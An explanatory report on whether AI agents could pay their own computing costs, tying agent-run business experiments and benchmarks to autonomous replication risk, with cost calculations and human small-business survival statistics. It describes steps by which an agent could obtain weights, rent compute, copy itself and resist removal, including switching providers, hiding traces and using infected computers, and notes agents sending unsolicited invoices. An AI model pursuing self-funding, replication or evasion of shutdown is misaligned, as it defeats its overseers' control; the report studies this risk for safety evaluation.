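# What revenue-generating AI agents would show about dangerous autonomy

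## Why does it matter whether an AI agent can pay its own way?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser, an email account or a bank account, to pursue a goal over many steps. The model itself only reads and writes text, and a surrounding program turns its output into actions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest design, a loop in which the model picks a tool, the program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks its next tool based on that result and the goal. An agent running a shop might check the stock, email a supplier, read the reply the next morning and change a price, then repeat the process for months.

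Every step an AI agent takes uses computing power, which somebody has to pay for. Normally the person or company that started the agent pays, and they can stop it by ending the payments. An agent that earned enough to cover its own bills would no longer depend on their money. Some AI safety researchers worry that it could then rent more computers and run copies of itself that nobody supervises.

They call this autonomous replication, meaning that an AI system obtains computing power and runs working copies of itself there without human help or permission. Estimates of the harm vary widely. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) presented *RepliBench*, its set of tests for this ability, it described outcomes ranging from an especially troublesome spam bot to costly cyberattacks, and said the damage might be hard to reverse. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models,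 wrote in 2025 that an AI able to improve itself and earn money without people would be "a striking new actor in economic and political life".

### The steps from one agent to many

An agent needs more than an income to get that far. UK AISI lists four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, running them on new machines, obtaining resources, and staying on those machines outside human control. A researcher at ARC Evals, a group that began testing for the danger a few years earlier, had made a similar list in *Autonomous replication and adaptation* that starts with making money. Together, the two lists give a chain of six steps: the agent has to obtain a model, obtain computing power, pay for it, keep running, make copies, and resist removal.

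An agent could obtain a model by stealing its weights, the numbers that training produces, from a developer that keeps them private. It could also download an open-weight model, which anyone may copy and run on suitable hardware, or rent one by sending text to a company's model over the internet and paying for each reply. An agent that rents has much less data to move because it doesn't have to copy the weights. *Personality self-replicators* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, uses the example of OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents. A few text files of about 50 kilobytes distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. Even if those files grew to a megabyte, a slow home connection could upload them in about a second. The same connection would need more than nine days to upload the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, which take up about a terabyte.

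An agent that rents its model needs only a small server, while one that runs its own weights needs expensive chips. One test task in *Autonomous replication and adaptation* requires eight graphics processors to run a 30-billion-parameter model, which is small by present standards. In either case, the agent must usually open an account with a hosting company, and it may have to get past an identity check at a bank or payment firm.

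Continuing to support itself is harder for an agent than starting to, because the world changes. The ARC Evals researcher gives ordinary examples, such as a website closing, a bank tightening its verification, or a new competitor making the agent's old business unprofitable. An agent that can truly replicate has to cope with about as much change as happens in a normal year.

Copying itself may be the easy part for an agent that rents its model. It starts a server, transfers its text files, installs freely available software and starts the new instance, all of which eggsyntax considers well within the reach of current models. An agent that carries its own weights has to move the large files and get them working on unfamiliar hardware.

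Finally, the copies have to survive attempts to remove them. *Personality self-replicators* describes four ways to intervene. The hosting company can shut down the server, the model's provider can refuse the agent's requests, payment firms can cut off its funds, and security experts can exploit flaws in its software. None of these is certain to work. The agent might switch to another provider, or to an open-weight model that no provider controls. The ARC Evals researcher thought an agent could plausibly survive if it could either hide its traces or draw computing power from many sources, but admitted knowing little about this.

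### Where money enters

Any agent has to pay for a server and for either model fees or rented chips to run its own model. If it trades, it also pays for advertising, goods and payment fees. Each copy adds to the cost. The definition in *Autonomous replication and adaptation* requires replicas to have roughly the same starting resources as the original, so an agent that started with $300 must raise another $300 for each copy.

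Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a September 2026 experiment in which seven agents, each using a different leading model, each received a computer, $300 and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they ran up about $2,800 in model fees, spent about $360 on real-world transactions, and earned nothing. Model fees made up nearly nine-tenths of the cost and exceeded the agents' combined $2,100, so somebody else must have paid at least part of the bill. On average, each agent would have had to take in about $150 a day to break even.

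Suppose an agent with those costs earned $160 a day. It would keep $10 a day, and after thirty days it could give one copy $300 to start with. If it earned exactly $150 a day, it could run indefinitely but never fund a copy, because that money has to come from a surplus.

An agent might also manage without an income, at least for a while. Some hosting companies offer free plans, as *Personality self-replicators* points out, and some owners leave a card number or a logged-in payment account within their agent's reach. One of the ARC Evals researcher's sample tasks involves a website that infects visitors' computers, which could give an agent computing power without paying for it. An income makes replication much easier to sustain, but lacking one does not by itself make an agent harmless.

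### Where the concern came from

The practice of testing whether language models can copy themselves owes much to ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became the independent organisation METR. According to its announcement, *ARC Evals new report*, the team aimed to give early warning of models with dangerous capabilities, and it had partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI for that purpose. Its first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), tested language models equipped with tools on twelve tasks that involved acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new obstacles. The team called these abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". The agents of the time could complete only the easiest tasks.

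The team was looking mainly for evidence of inability. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes described the plan as turning a feared scenario into a concrete test, so that testers could rule out a range of threats as long as a model lacked certain properties. The test was whether anybody could get a model, with further training if necessary, to replicate, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Failure at an essential step would be reassuring, but success at one step would settle much less because the model would still have to complete the others.

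*Autonomous replication and adaptation*, the follow-up by a member of the team, includes finding a way to make money only in the harder of its two lists of tasks. The researcher presented it as a rough attempt, on a par with a talk at a lab meeting. The basic list has tasks that nearly any agent capable of replicating should manage, such as opening an email account, setting up a Bitcoin wallet or installing a small model on a rented server. The harder list includes building a booking website for a freelance client who offers about $2,000 and obtaining a student's password with a deceptive email. The researcher thought that an agent able to complete even a few of these harder tasks might deserve closer investigation. The worry behind the exercise was that a system could command billions of dollars from cybercrime or outsourced work and improve its own skills in areas such as the design of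 biological weapons.

Models have improved a lot since then. UK AISI found in 2025 that the best of them could do many of the component tasks but not all. By the end of that year, it was seeing fast gains in self-replication skills, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

Tests in which agents run businesses grew partly out of testing for dangerous capabilities. Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview of June 2026, Backlund recalled that they had begun with unpublished tests of dangerous capabilities, with Anthropic among their early customers. They then wanted a public test, and in early 2025 people were starting to talk about companies that would run themselves. The founders looked for the simplest possible business and chose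 a vending machine. The result was Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee.

Backlund and Petersson designed the simulation chiefly to test whether an agent could stay coherent over a long stretch of simple work, but safety was one of their other motives. They noted that the simulation also measures the ability to acquire capital, which many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require. They acknowledged that developers might use such a test to improve the ability it was meant to monitor. The simulation doesn't require the agent to copy itself or hide, so a high score is evidence that the agent can earn money under conditions the designers chose, but little evidence about the other steps toward dangerous autonomy.

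Andon Labs then put agents in charge of real vending machines, beginning with a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company continued because it wanted to expose safety problems before they could cause widespread harm, and that it watched for both growing business skill and misbehaviour such as deception.

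### Some terms for judging a success

If an agent does make a profit, how surprising is that, and how much should anyone conclude from it? A few terms from statistics and risk management help answer these questions, and a restaurant can illustrate all of them.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a group of comparable cases, regardless of the details of any individual case. If 100 restaurants opened in a town five years ago and 50 are still trading, the base rate of survival over five years is one half. The group used to calculate the base rate is called the reference class, here all the restaurants that opened in the town that year. A different class, such as restaurants whose owners had never run one before, might have a very different base rate. In practice, much of the disagreement is about which class to use.

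Survivorship bias is the error of judging only from successes because the failures are no longer visible. Somebody who counts the busy restaurants on a main street may think restaurants are a safe investment, because the ones that closed are no longer there to count. A threshold is a test result, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated response. For example, a restaurant owner might decide before opening day to close if the savings fall below $20,000. In AI safety, the response might be tighter security or a delay in releasing a model. Fixing the result beforehand matters because it is easy to explain away an unwelcome figure after seeing it.

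### Two quick readings

An agent that pays its own bills has escaped one form of control, because its owner can no longer stop it by refusing to pay. Earning money was also among the harder tasks on the ARC Evals researcher's list. But a profitable agent is not necessarily close to being out of control. It may keep its money in an account that a company holds, and run on a server and a model that other companies can switch off. Its profit does not show whether it can copy itself or resist removal. The profit may also be partly due to luck or human help, and the public is more likely to hear about the agent that earned money than about the many that did not. *Personality self-replicators* mentions that some attempts by agents to fund themselves do succeed, but warns that it is hard to tell fact from hype, since one of the products on sale is a guide to making money with agents.

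AI agents that lose money in a test could still be dangerous. At the end of November 2026, three leading models founded fifteen real businesses for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and every business lost money, from $18 to $503. But the test lasted only 77 hours, and its rules forbade cold outreach and required easy refunds, as Faisal reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). An agent that nobody controls would not have to follow such rules and could turn to fraud or theft. An average loss can also hide a rare success, which would matter far more for agents than for restaurants if the successful agent could spend its surplus on copies of itself.

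## What would covering its own costs mean?

An agent covers its own costs if the money it earns over a stated period at least equals everything that anyone spends to keep it earning. Such an agent is self-funding, and whatever it has left is its surplus:

surplus = revenue − (computing + goods + advertising + fees + capital used up + human help at a market wage)

The items in brackets make up the full cost. Computing covers the model and the server that runs the agent's program. Goods are whatever the agent buys to fulfil its orders, and fees go to banks, payment firms and landlords. Human help counts at the rate a stranger would charge, even if a researcher provides it for free.

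Capital used up is money or equipment that somebody gave the agent and that it no longer has. It is easy to overlook because an agent with money in the bank looks solvent. The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' three-day test started with $2,100 between them, sold nothing, and finished with $1,740.20. The instructions for the shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* gave the agent a starting balance and said that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. An agent could avoid bankruptcy under that rule for months by spending its starting money slowly. If $50 of the starting money went on advertising and is already counted as an advertising cost, it should not be counted again as capital used up.

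Revenue should include only money that outside customers pay for their own reasons and do not get back as a refund. Three examples from Bottleneck Labs' tests would not count. One agent sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350 to strangers who had ordered nothing, and another paid itself $5. In an earlier test, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent spent $99.50 on a user-testing service and set up the campaign so that the testers had an incentive to buy its app.

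The result also depends on when the accounts close. A shop that has just bought a month's stock appears to be losing money, and one that sells its opening stock without reordering appears profitable for a while. The original Vending-Bench dealt with this by counting unsold stock at cost along with cash, whereas its successor counts only the bank balance. Cash is the better measure for an agent that has to support itself, because it can't pay a hosting company with unsold stock.

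### Four different claims

The claim that an agent "makes money" could mean any of four things. In the invented example below, an agent takes in $1,000 in a month, and each row subtracts a further cost from the row above.

| Claim | Further cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| It made sales | None | $1,000 |
| It made a trading profit | $700 for goods, advertising, fees and capital used up | $300 |
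| It also paid for its computing | $200 for the model and a server | $100 |
| It also paid for the people and accounts it relied on | $150 for six hours of help at $25 an hour | −$50 |

This agent has customers, a trading profit and enough money for its computing bill, but it isn't self-funding. Somebody does $150 worth of unpaid work for it each month, and it would lose money if it had to pay for that work.

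Sales alone are weak evidence that an agent can cover its costs, because it can buy sales with advertising. Same Day Funeral Programs, one of the fifteen businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench, made two sales and lost $503, according to Andon Labs. Faisal puts its revenue at $338, so it must have spent about $841.

Published accounts often report only the trading profit. *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation in which an agent runs vending machines for 180 days, starts the agent with about $40,000 and gives it a daily financial statement. The statement has columns for rent, labour, a daily fee and fines for expired goods, but none for computing. Faisal points out that the losses in Make Me a Million-Bench also leave out computing costs. Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of whether a model can trade, but the result then doesn't show that the agent could pay for itself.

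Human help is the hardest cost to measure. Andon Labs charges the agents that run its real vending machines a fee when staff order or restock for them, so some of this labour appears in the accounts. The work of setting up a test usually isn't counted. Bottleneck Labs gave each of its seven agents a computer, a bank account, a payment account, an email address and web search services. In the earlier test, the agent received a finished app that already had 61 users.

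A market wage would cover the hours this work took, but a person who opens a bank account for an agent also accepts legal responsibility for it. An agent without an owner would have to do without an account, get one by deception, or pay someone to take the risk, presumably at well above an ordinary wage.

### How the computing bill adds up

Companies that rent out models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge more for output, the text a model writes, than for input, the text it reads. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026).

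Input can still make up most of an agent's bill. A model does not retain its previous steps, so the surrounding program has to resend the task's history each time. The seven Bottleneck Labs agents read 274 million tokens and wrote 7.2 million, a ratio of about 38 to one. At Astra's launch prices, the input would have cost $2,740 and the output $360. The agents actually used seven models with different prices, and the total came to about $2,800.

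Providers reduce the cost of rereading by storing text that a model has already processed, which they call caching. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists a 90% discount for reading stored text and a 25% surcharge for storing it. If the discount had applied to all 274 million input tokens, they would have cost $274. The whole bill at Astra's prices could therefore have been anywhere from about $630 to $3,100, depending on how well the agents' program used caching, which is unrelated to how good the agents were at business.

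A busy agent can cost several hundred dollars a day to run. In the 24-hour test with the app, the agent's cash fell by the $99.50 it spent on testers, but Bottleneck Labs reported a loss of $447. The other $347.50 probably went to computing, since the agent read 320.7 million tokens. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* gives a similar figure, $571 in tokens, for a day spent on a video game.

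### A worked example from Vending-Bench 2

Vending-Bench 2 gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* reports that a model averages 60 to 100 million output tokens per run. At Astra's launch price, that output would cost $3,000 to $5,000, not counting input.

But the actual bill was much smaller. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a year with Astra at $810, which would buy only about 16 million tokens even if it all went on output. Astra may write far less than other models, or the 60 to 100 million tokens may be mostly input, which would cost $600 to $1,000 at Astra's input price. Either way, $810 is the better figure to use. Andon Labs calculates such costs without caching, so an operator who used caching might pay less.

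Astra finished the year with an average of $15,515. Subtracting the $500 it started with leaves a trading profit of $15,015, and subtracting $810 for computing leaves $14,205. Computing cost about 5% of the trading profit, so the agent could easily have covered it.

The simulation may already charge the agent for computing. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a machine-written summary of the benchmark, lists a charge of $100 per million output tokens among the agent's instructions. If the simulation deducts that charge from the balance, subtracting the $810 as well counts some of the computing twice, and the true figure is somewhat higher than $14,205. Either way, the agent covers its computing costs.

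Labour makes more difference. The simulated agent restocks its machine with a software tool, but in the real San Francisco somebody would have to carry the drinks from the storeroom on Mission Street to the machine on Bay Street. If a person made that trip twice a week, took two hours each time and charged $25 an hour, the labour would cost $5,200 a year and reduce Astra's surplus to about $9,000. Claude Fable 5.1, which finished with an average of $5,422, would go from a gain of $4,922 to a small loss even before paying for its computing.

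A simulated year is cheap partly because the agent has little to do. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or roughly 8 to 16 per simulated day, and customers come to the machine without advertising. The Bottleneck Labs agents had to find their own customers. They made 27,053 tool calls, about 1,290 per agent per day, even though most chose to sleep much of the time. Computing cost about $133 per agent per day, compared with $2.22 per simulated day for Astra. An agent with a steady, simple business might have costs closer to Astra's, but it would have to get such a business first.

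### The bills of an agent outside its developer's control

All these costs are for an agent that a company is willing to sell model access to. If its provider cut it off, the agent would need an open-weight or stolen model, and processors to run it on. Specialised AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), so an agent with a few hundred dollars would have to rent them.

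A 500-billion-parameter model that takes up a terabyte, spread over eight chips, needs at least 125 gigabytes of memory on each, plus some room for the text it is processing. Rents depend on the chip and the contract, but at an assumed $2 an hour for each chip, the agent would pay $384 a day, or $11,520 for a 30-day month. Each extra dollar of total hourly rent would add $720 to the monthly bill.

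Astra's trading profit in Vending-Bench 2 comes to about $1,250 a month, less than the $1,440 that even one such chip would cost. The simulated business easily covers its bill from OpenAI, but it would fall far short if the agent had to rent a whole server for a model of this size.

Much of the difference comes from idle time. A customer who pays by the token pays nothing while the model is idle, but rent on a server continues. One of the Bottleneck Labs agents was idle for more than 40 hours straight, which would have cost $640 in rent on the eight chips. A single vending machine could not keep such a server busy. An agent could reduce the waste by running many businesses at once or sharing the server with other agents, but then it would need enough profitable work for all of them.

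A smaller model would be much cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. The best Vending-Bench 2 score has risen by about $822 a month, so a model one year behind Astra might finish with roughly $5,650, a profit of about $430 a month. If a suitable card rented for 40 cents an hour, which is also an assumed price, it would cost $288 a month. That would leave the agent about $140 a month, as long as somebody restocked the machine for free.

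This estimate is rough, since a small model may be further behind in business than in the tests Epoch AI used. But it suggests that an uncontrolled agent could break even most cheaply with a modest model and a business that needs little human labour. The agent might also rent an open-weight model by the token from a hosting company. This would avoid paying for idle hardware, but the agent would still need a company to accept its money.

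### How falling prices lower the bar

The amount an agent has to earn can fall even if the agent gets no better at business. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

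The Bottleneck Labs agents, for example, each needed about $150 a day to break even. The table assumes that computing for the same work gets 13 times cheaper each year, while other costs stay the same.

| | Computing per day | Other costs per day | Revenue needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | $133 | $17 | $150 |
| One year later | $10 | $17 | $27 |
| Two years later | $1 | $17 | $18 |

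An agent that earned $30 a day would lose $120 a day at the 2026 price and make about $3 a day a year later. It would become self-funding while selling the same things to the same customers. The next year's price fall would help it much less, because by then most of its costs would be for things other than computing. If it also needed an hour of human help a day at $25, it would have to earn at least $42 a day to break even, however cheap models became.

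The 13-fold rate may not carry over to business, because it comes from exams and games, where a computer can check the answer. Individual cases also differ widely. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, reaching that score cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study of model prices, cites estimates of the yearly fall from about threefold to 1,000-fold. Even a threefold fall would reduce the $150 in the table to about $60 after one year.

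The price of a particular model can also rise. Artificial Analysis notes that Astra launched at two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Willison reported that Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December 2026. These increases are compatible with Epoch AI's finding. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) explains that the finding concerns the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance, not the average price of models. An agent benefits only if it can switch to a cheaper model that does the job as well. An agent that runs its own model has to find a better model to download, because the cost of a given AI performance has fallen six times faster than the price of computing, by Roodman and Bye's comparison.

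Vending-Bench 2 offers more direct evidence about business. In September 2026, three weeks after Astra's launch, Andon Labs reported that the newer GPT-6 Sol had achieved 93% of Astra's score with a computing bill of $104 instead of $810. The saving hardly mattered in the simulation, where computing was a small part of the cost. For an agent that spends most of its money on computing, an eightfold saving could turn a loss into a surplus.

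But cheaper models also help an agent's competitors, which could lower the prices it can charge. When Andon Labs had three agents run vending machines at the same location, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, compared with $14,428 when it ran alone. If many people can start the same kind of agent for a few dollars a day, revenue may fall along with the cost of computing.

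## How often do small businesses run by people survive and make a profit?

People who start businesses also have to pay their bills and keep ahead of competitors, and governments have tracked their results for decades. In the United States, about half of new business locations close within five years. Statisticians know less about how many businesses make a profit, because they rely on owners' reports, and even less about how many owners end up better off than they would have been in a job.

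### How long new businesses last

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks each year's new business locations. Of the private locations that opened in the year to March 2013, 79.6% were still operating after one year, 50.6% after five years and 34.7% after ten.

The risk of closing was highest at the start. About 20% closed in the first year and 13% of the survivors in the second, but from the sixth year to the tenth the yearly rate averaged only about 7%. An establishment that reached its fifth year had a 69% chance of reaching its tenth, while a new one had only a 51% chance of reaching its fifth. This could be because owners get better with practice or because the weakest businesses close first, and the survival figures can't show which.

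Even in their first year, few businesses close in a period as short as most tests of AI agents. If first-year closures were spread evenly, 98% of new establishments would survive any given month, and about 99.8% would survive 77 hours, the length of Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench. An agent that is still trading after a month has therefore only done what nearly every new business run by people does.

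Survival also varies by industry. The table shows the percentage of the 2013 group still operating in a few of them.

| Industry | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 84.2 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| Accommodation and food | 82.5 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| All private establishments | 79.6 | 50.6 | 34.7 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 77.0 | 46.3 | 30.9 |
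| Information | 74.9 | 44.3 | 29.1 |

Mining had the lowest ten-year survival rate, at 24.5%, followed by information. Farming, forestry and fishing had the highest, at 50.5%. Information includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and some software companies. It already had the lowest four-year survival rate among businesses that opened in 1998, at 38%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New business establishments* (2005). In both groups, the industry that includes restaurants had a survival rate close to or above the average, despite restaurants' reputation for failing quickly.

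### Newer figures and the effect of timing

The national five-year survival rate has changed little. Axios (2025) reported from the same federal data that 51.6% of establishments that opened in the year to March 2019 survived five years, even though the pandemic began when they were one or two years old.

Later groups seem to have done slightly worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1-year survival rates for new business establishments by year and location* (2024) shows that in all nine regions of the country, a smaller share of the businesses that opened in 2022 survived their first year than of those that opened in 2013. In Florida, 45.2% of the 75,380 establishments that opened in the year to March 2021 lasted five years, down from 49.4% for the previous year's group, according to WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026). But one state is a poor guide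 to the whole country, since state rates for 2019 openings ranged from 41.1% in Washington to 57.6% in West Virginia.

Businesses that open during a recession are less likely to survive. The Utah Department of Workforce Services' *Establishment Turnover in Utah* (2025) compares local businesses that opened in 2004 and 2008. Of those that opened in 2004, 77.6% lasted a year and nearly half lasted five years. Of those that opened in 2008, as the financial crisis hit, 71.1% lasted a year and 42.4% lasted five years. The 2008 owners were probably not much less able than the 2004 owners, so a single year's results partly reflect the state of the economy rather than the owners' skill.

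Even so, first-year survival is fairly stable. It stayed between 71.4% and 84.6% across all nine regions and every opening year from 1994 to 2022, so a guess of 80% would always have been within nine percentage points.

Few businesses last a generation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 18% of establishments that opened in the year to March 1994 were still open 23 years later (*18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open*, 2018). Sherwood News (2025) puts the share at about 13% after thirty years.

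The UK's Office for National Statistics found that 38.4% of businesses that started in 2019 survived for five years, 13 percentage points below the American rate for the same period. Much of the gap may reflect how the two countries count.

### What the survival figures count

The American series covers employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics builds it from their unemployment insurance reports, which cover nearly 97% of jobs outside farming. Most new establishments are small, and their average size fell from 6.4 employees in 1996 to 2.7 in 2021.

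According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, an establishment is a single place of business, and its age is counted from when it first has employees. A new branch of a coffee chain counts as a new establishment even though a large company backs it. This probably makes survival look somewhat easier than it is for a person starting alone.

The series also misses the quickest failures. The Bureau compares the establishments that have employees each March with those that had them the March before. A shop that opens in May and closes in December has no employees in either March, so it never joins a group or counts as a closure. The true first-year survival rate must therefore be lower than 80%, although the published figures can't show by how much. This matters for comparisons with AI agents, which can start a business and abandon it within days.

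Most one-person businesses are missing from these figures. The United States has about 36.2 million small firms, according to *Small business statistics and trends every owner should know in 2026* (2026), an article by the lender SoFi. The Oregon Employment Department's *The Age of Oregon’s Private Business Establishments* reports only about 9.3 million private establishments with employees nationwide in March 2025. Every firm with employees has at least one establishment, so about 27 million firms, or three-quarters of the total, must have no employees. The U.S. Census Bureau's data on business openings and closings also leave out self-employed people.

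The British series includes more very small businesses because it covers any business that has registered for value-added tax or the payroll tax system, even a person working alone. About 70% of the businesses that started in 2024 had at most one employee. The series also includes some registrations that were hardly businesses. The West Midlands had the lowest five-year survival rate of any region, at 30.6%, which the Office for National Statistics attributes largely to multiple registrations at the same address.

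In another respect, the British method is more generous. It counts a business as surviving a year if it has any sales or employees at any time in that year, even if it closes in January. The methods differ in so many ways that the lower British rate is weak evidence that British businesses do worse, but it does suggest that survival rates fall when a series includes more one-person firms. The British series still leaves out many firms. It covers about 2.9 million businesses, while official estimates put the UK total at 5.6 million (Ingham, 2026, *UK business population falls by 104,000 as self-employed numbers drop*).

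### How many make a profit

A business can stay open for years without making money. The broadest evidence on profit comes from tax returns. In the United States, sole proprietors, who each own an unincorporated business alone, report its income and expenses on their personal tax returns. Internal Revenue Service statistics show that roughly three-quarters of them report a profit in a typical year, and most of the rest report a loss.

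The three-quarters figure is much higher than the survival rates, but making a profit in one year is an easier test. People whose businesses closed in earlier years no longer file returns for them, so their losses aren't counted. The profit can also be tiny. Someone who tutors for two hours a week and buys a few textbooks will usually make a profit. Sole proprietors also can't deduct a wage for their own work, so their profit includes their pay.

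Tax returns also understate what owners earn. The Internal Revenue Service estimates from its audits that taxpayers fail to report more than half of the income that no employer, bank or other third party reports to the agency. Some sole proprietors who report a loss therefore probably made a profit.

According to the Census Bureau, about 26.5 million businesses without employees had combined revenue of roughly $1.3 trillion in 2018, an average of about $49,000 each. Owners have to pay for goods, travel, advertising and other expenses out of that revenue before they earn anything. The average is also a poor guide to the typical business, because the largest earners pull it up and the Bureau includes many businesses that take in only a few thousand dollars a year.

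In ordinary years, roughly half of the firms with employees in the Federal Reserve's Small Business Credit Survey say they made a profit in the previous year. The others broke even or lost money. The sample isn't random, but the Federal Reserve weights the answers to match the mix of firms in the country.

That rate is lower than the one for sole proprietors partly because of accounting. The owner of an incorporated business can draw a salary, which counts as a cost. If the owner takes $80,000 in salary and the firm breaks even, the survey records no profit, even though the owner has made a good living. A sole proprietor who earns $2,000 counts as profitable.

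### Whether owners would earn more in a job

A fairer measure of profit also subtracts the wages the owner could have earned elsewhere. Suppose a self-employed designer takes in $50,000 a year, spends $15,000 on the business and works 2,000 hours. The tax return shows a profit of $35,000. If an employer would have paid $25 an hour for the same work, the designer gave up $50,000 in wages and is $15,000 worse off.

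In *Does Entrepreneurship Pay?* (2000), the economist Barton Hamilton made this comparison using survey data on American men from the 1980s. Most business owners started out earning less than they could have expected to earn in a job, and their earnings grew more slowly. After ten years in business, the median owner earned 35% less than a comparable employee. Hamilton measured owners' earnings in three ways, including the money they drew from the business and the change in its value, and found a similar gap with each.

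Hamilton concluded that many owners accept lower pay because they value being their own boss. He found that the gap could not be accounted for by people with poor job prospects being more likely to start businesses.

Owners also put money into their businesses that they could have invested elsewhere. In *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment* (2002), Tobias Moskowitz and Annette Vissing-Jørgensen estimated that privately held American businesses returned no more than shares in public companies. This was surprising because owners take far more risk than somebody who holds shares in hundreds of companies. About three-quarters of all private business wealth belonged to households with at least half of their net worth in private businesses.

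Later research has weakened both findings. *Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited* (Katya Kartashova, 2014) repeated the investment study and got the same result for the 1990s, but with data up to 2010 added, private businesses earned higher returns than public shares. The original result depended heavily on a decade in which the stock market did unusually well.

The earnings gap may be partly measurement error. *Are Household Surveys Like Tax Forms?* (Hurst, Li and Pugsley, 2014) compared the income people reported in household surveys with what they spent, and estimated that self-employed people leave out about a quarter of their income. If that applied to Hamilton's owners, a man who reported $65 for every $100 an employee earned would really have made about $87, and the gap would shrink from 35% to 13%.

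The results also depend on which owners a study counts. *Smart and Illicit* (2017), by Ross Levine and Yona Rubinstein, separated owners who had incorporated their businesses from those who had not. The incorporated owners earned more than comparable employees, and the unincorporated ones earned less. Gustavo Manso's *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (2016) followed people over their careers and found that trying self-employment cost them little, because those who did badly could soon go back to a job.

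The typical unincorporated owner probably still earns less than they would in a job, but by a smaller margin than Hamilton estimated. An AI agent doesn't have to match what a person could earn in a job to keep going. A person who could earn $50,000 a year elsewhere has a good reason to close a business that yields $10,000, and also has to pay for food and rent. An agent that costs $3,000 a year to run could cover its costs from the same business and have $7,000 left over. Some of the businesses that people abandon might therefore earn enough to keep an agent running, provided that it could operate them without much human help.

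### Why closing is not always failing

Owners close businesses for many reasons, such as retirement, illness, a good job offer or a sale. *Redefining Business Success* (Brian Headd, 2003) reports that in a Census Bureau survey, about a third of the owners whose businesses had closed said the business was successful when it closed.

About 49% of the establishments that opened in the year to March 2013 closed within five years. If the same share of those, a third, were successful when they closed, then about 33% of the original group closed as failures and 67% either survived or closed while successful. This estimate is rough because it combines data from different decades, and owners may remember a closed business as more successful than it was, but it would still be wrong to treat every closure as a failure.

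British insolvency figures suggest that few business closures leave a legal record of unpaid debts. About 271,000 UK businesses, or 9.4% of the total, closed in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Active business count returns above 2019 level after two years of decline*). The insolvency rate is 116 per 10,000 businesses, or about 1.2% (EconoTimes, *UK Data Show Firms With 20 to 49 Employees Had the Highest*). If the two figures covered the same businesses, about one closure in eight would involve insolvency.

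Businesses under two years old have the lowest insolvency rate, 37 per 10,000, even though young businesses are the most likely to close. Most of those that close probably either stop before they owe much or have owners who pay off the debts themselves. A low insolvency rate doesn't mean that the owners got their money back. Somebody who spends $20,000 of savings on a shop and closes it with every bill paid has lost $20,000 without becoming insolvent.

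Official figures can also count a business as closed when it has only stopped employing people. For example, a café owner might let the last waiter go and carry on alone. The Office for National Statistics counts this as a death in its separate figures for employers. In accommodation and food services, those figures include 27,180 deaths in 2024, about a thousand more than the number of businesses that stopped trading.

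### Why surviving is not always succeeding

A business that loses money can stay open as long as someone is willing to cover its losses. In the years before the pandemic, small firms in the Federal Reserve's survey most often reported dealing with financial difficulties by using their owners' personal money. Owners can also work longer hours without pay or ask relatives to help.

Survival rates don't count the money owners lose or the unpaid work they do. A shop that loses $1,000 a month can stay open for five years if its owner has $60,000 in savings, which would put it among the half of American businesses that last that long. If the owner also works there full time without pay, the true loss is several times larger.

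An agent that depends on this kind of help from its operator is not self-funding. Many owners of surviving small businesses also depend on such help, so survival rates overstate how many people would meet the same standard.

The share of people who succeed in business therefore depends heavily on the definition:

| What counts as success | Who is in the group | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Open after one year | New US establishments with employees | 80% |
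| Open after five years | New US establishments with employees | 51% |
| Open after five years, or successful at closure | New US establishments with employees | About 67%, a rough estimate |
| Open after five years | New UK businesses registered for tax | 38% |
| Open after ten years | New US establishments with employees | 35% |
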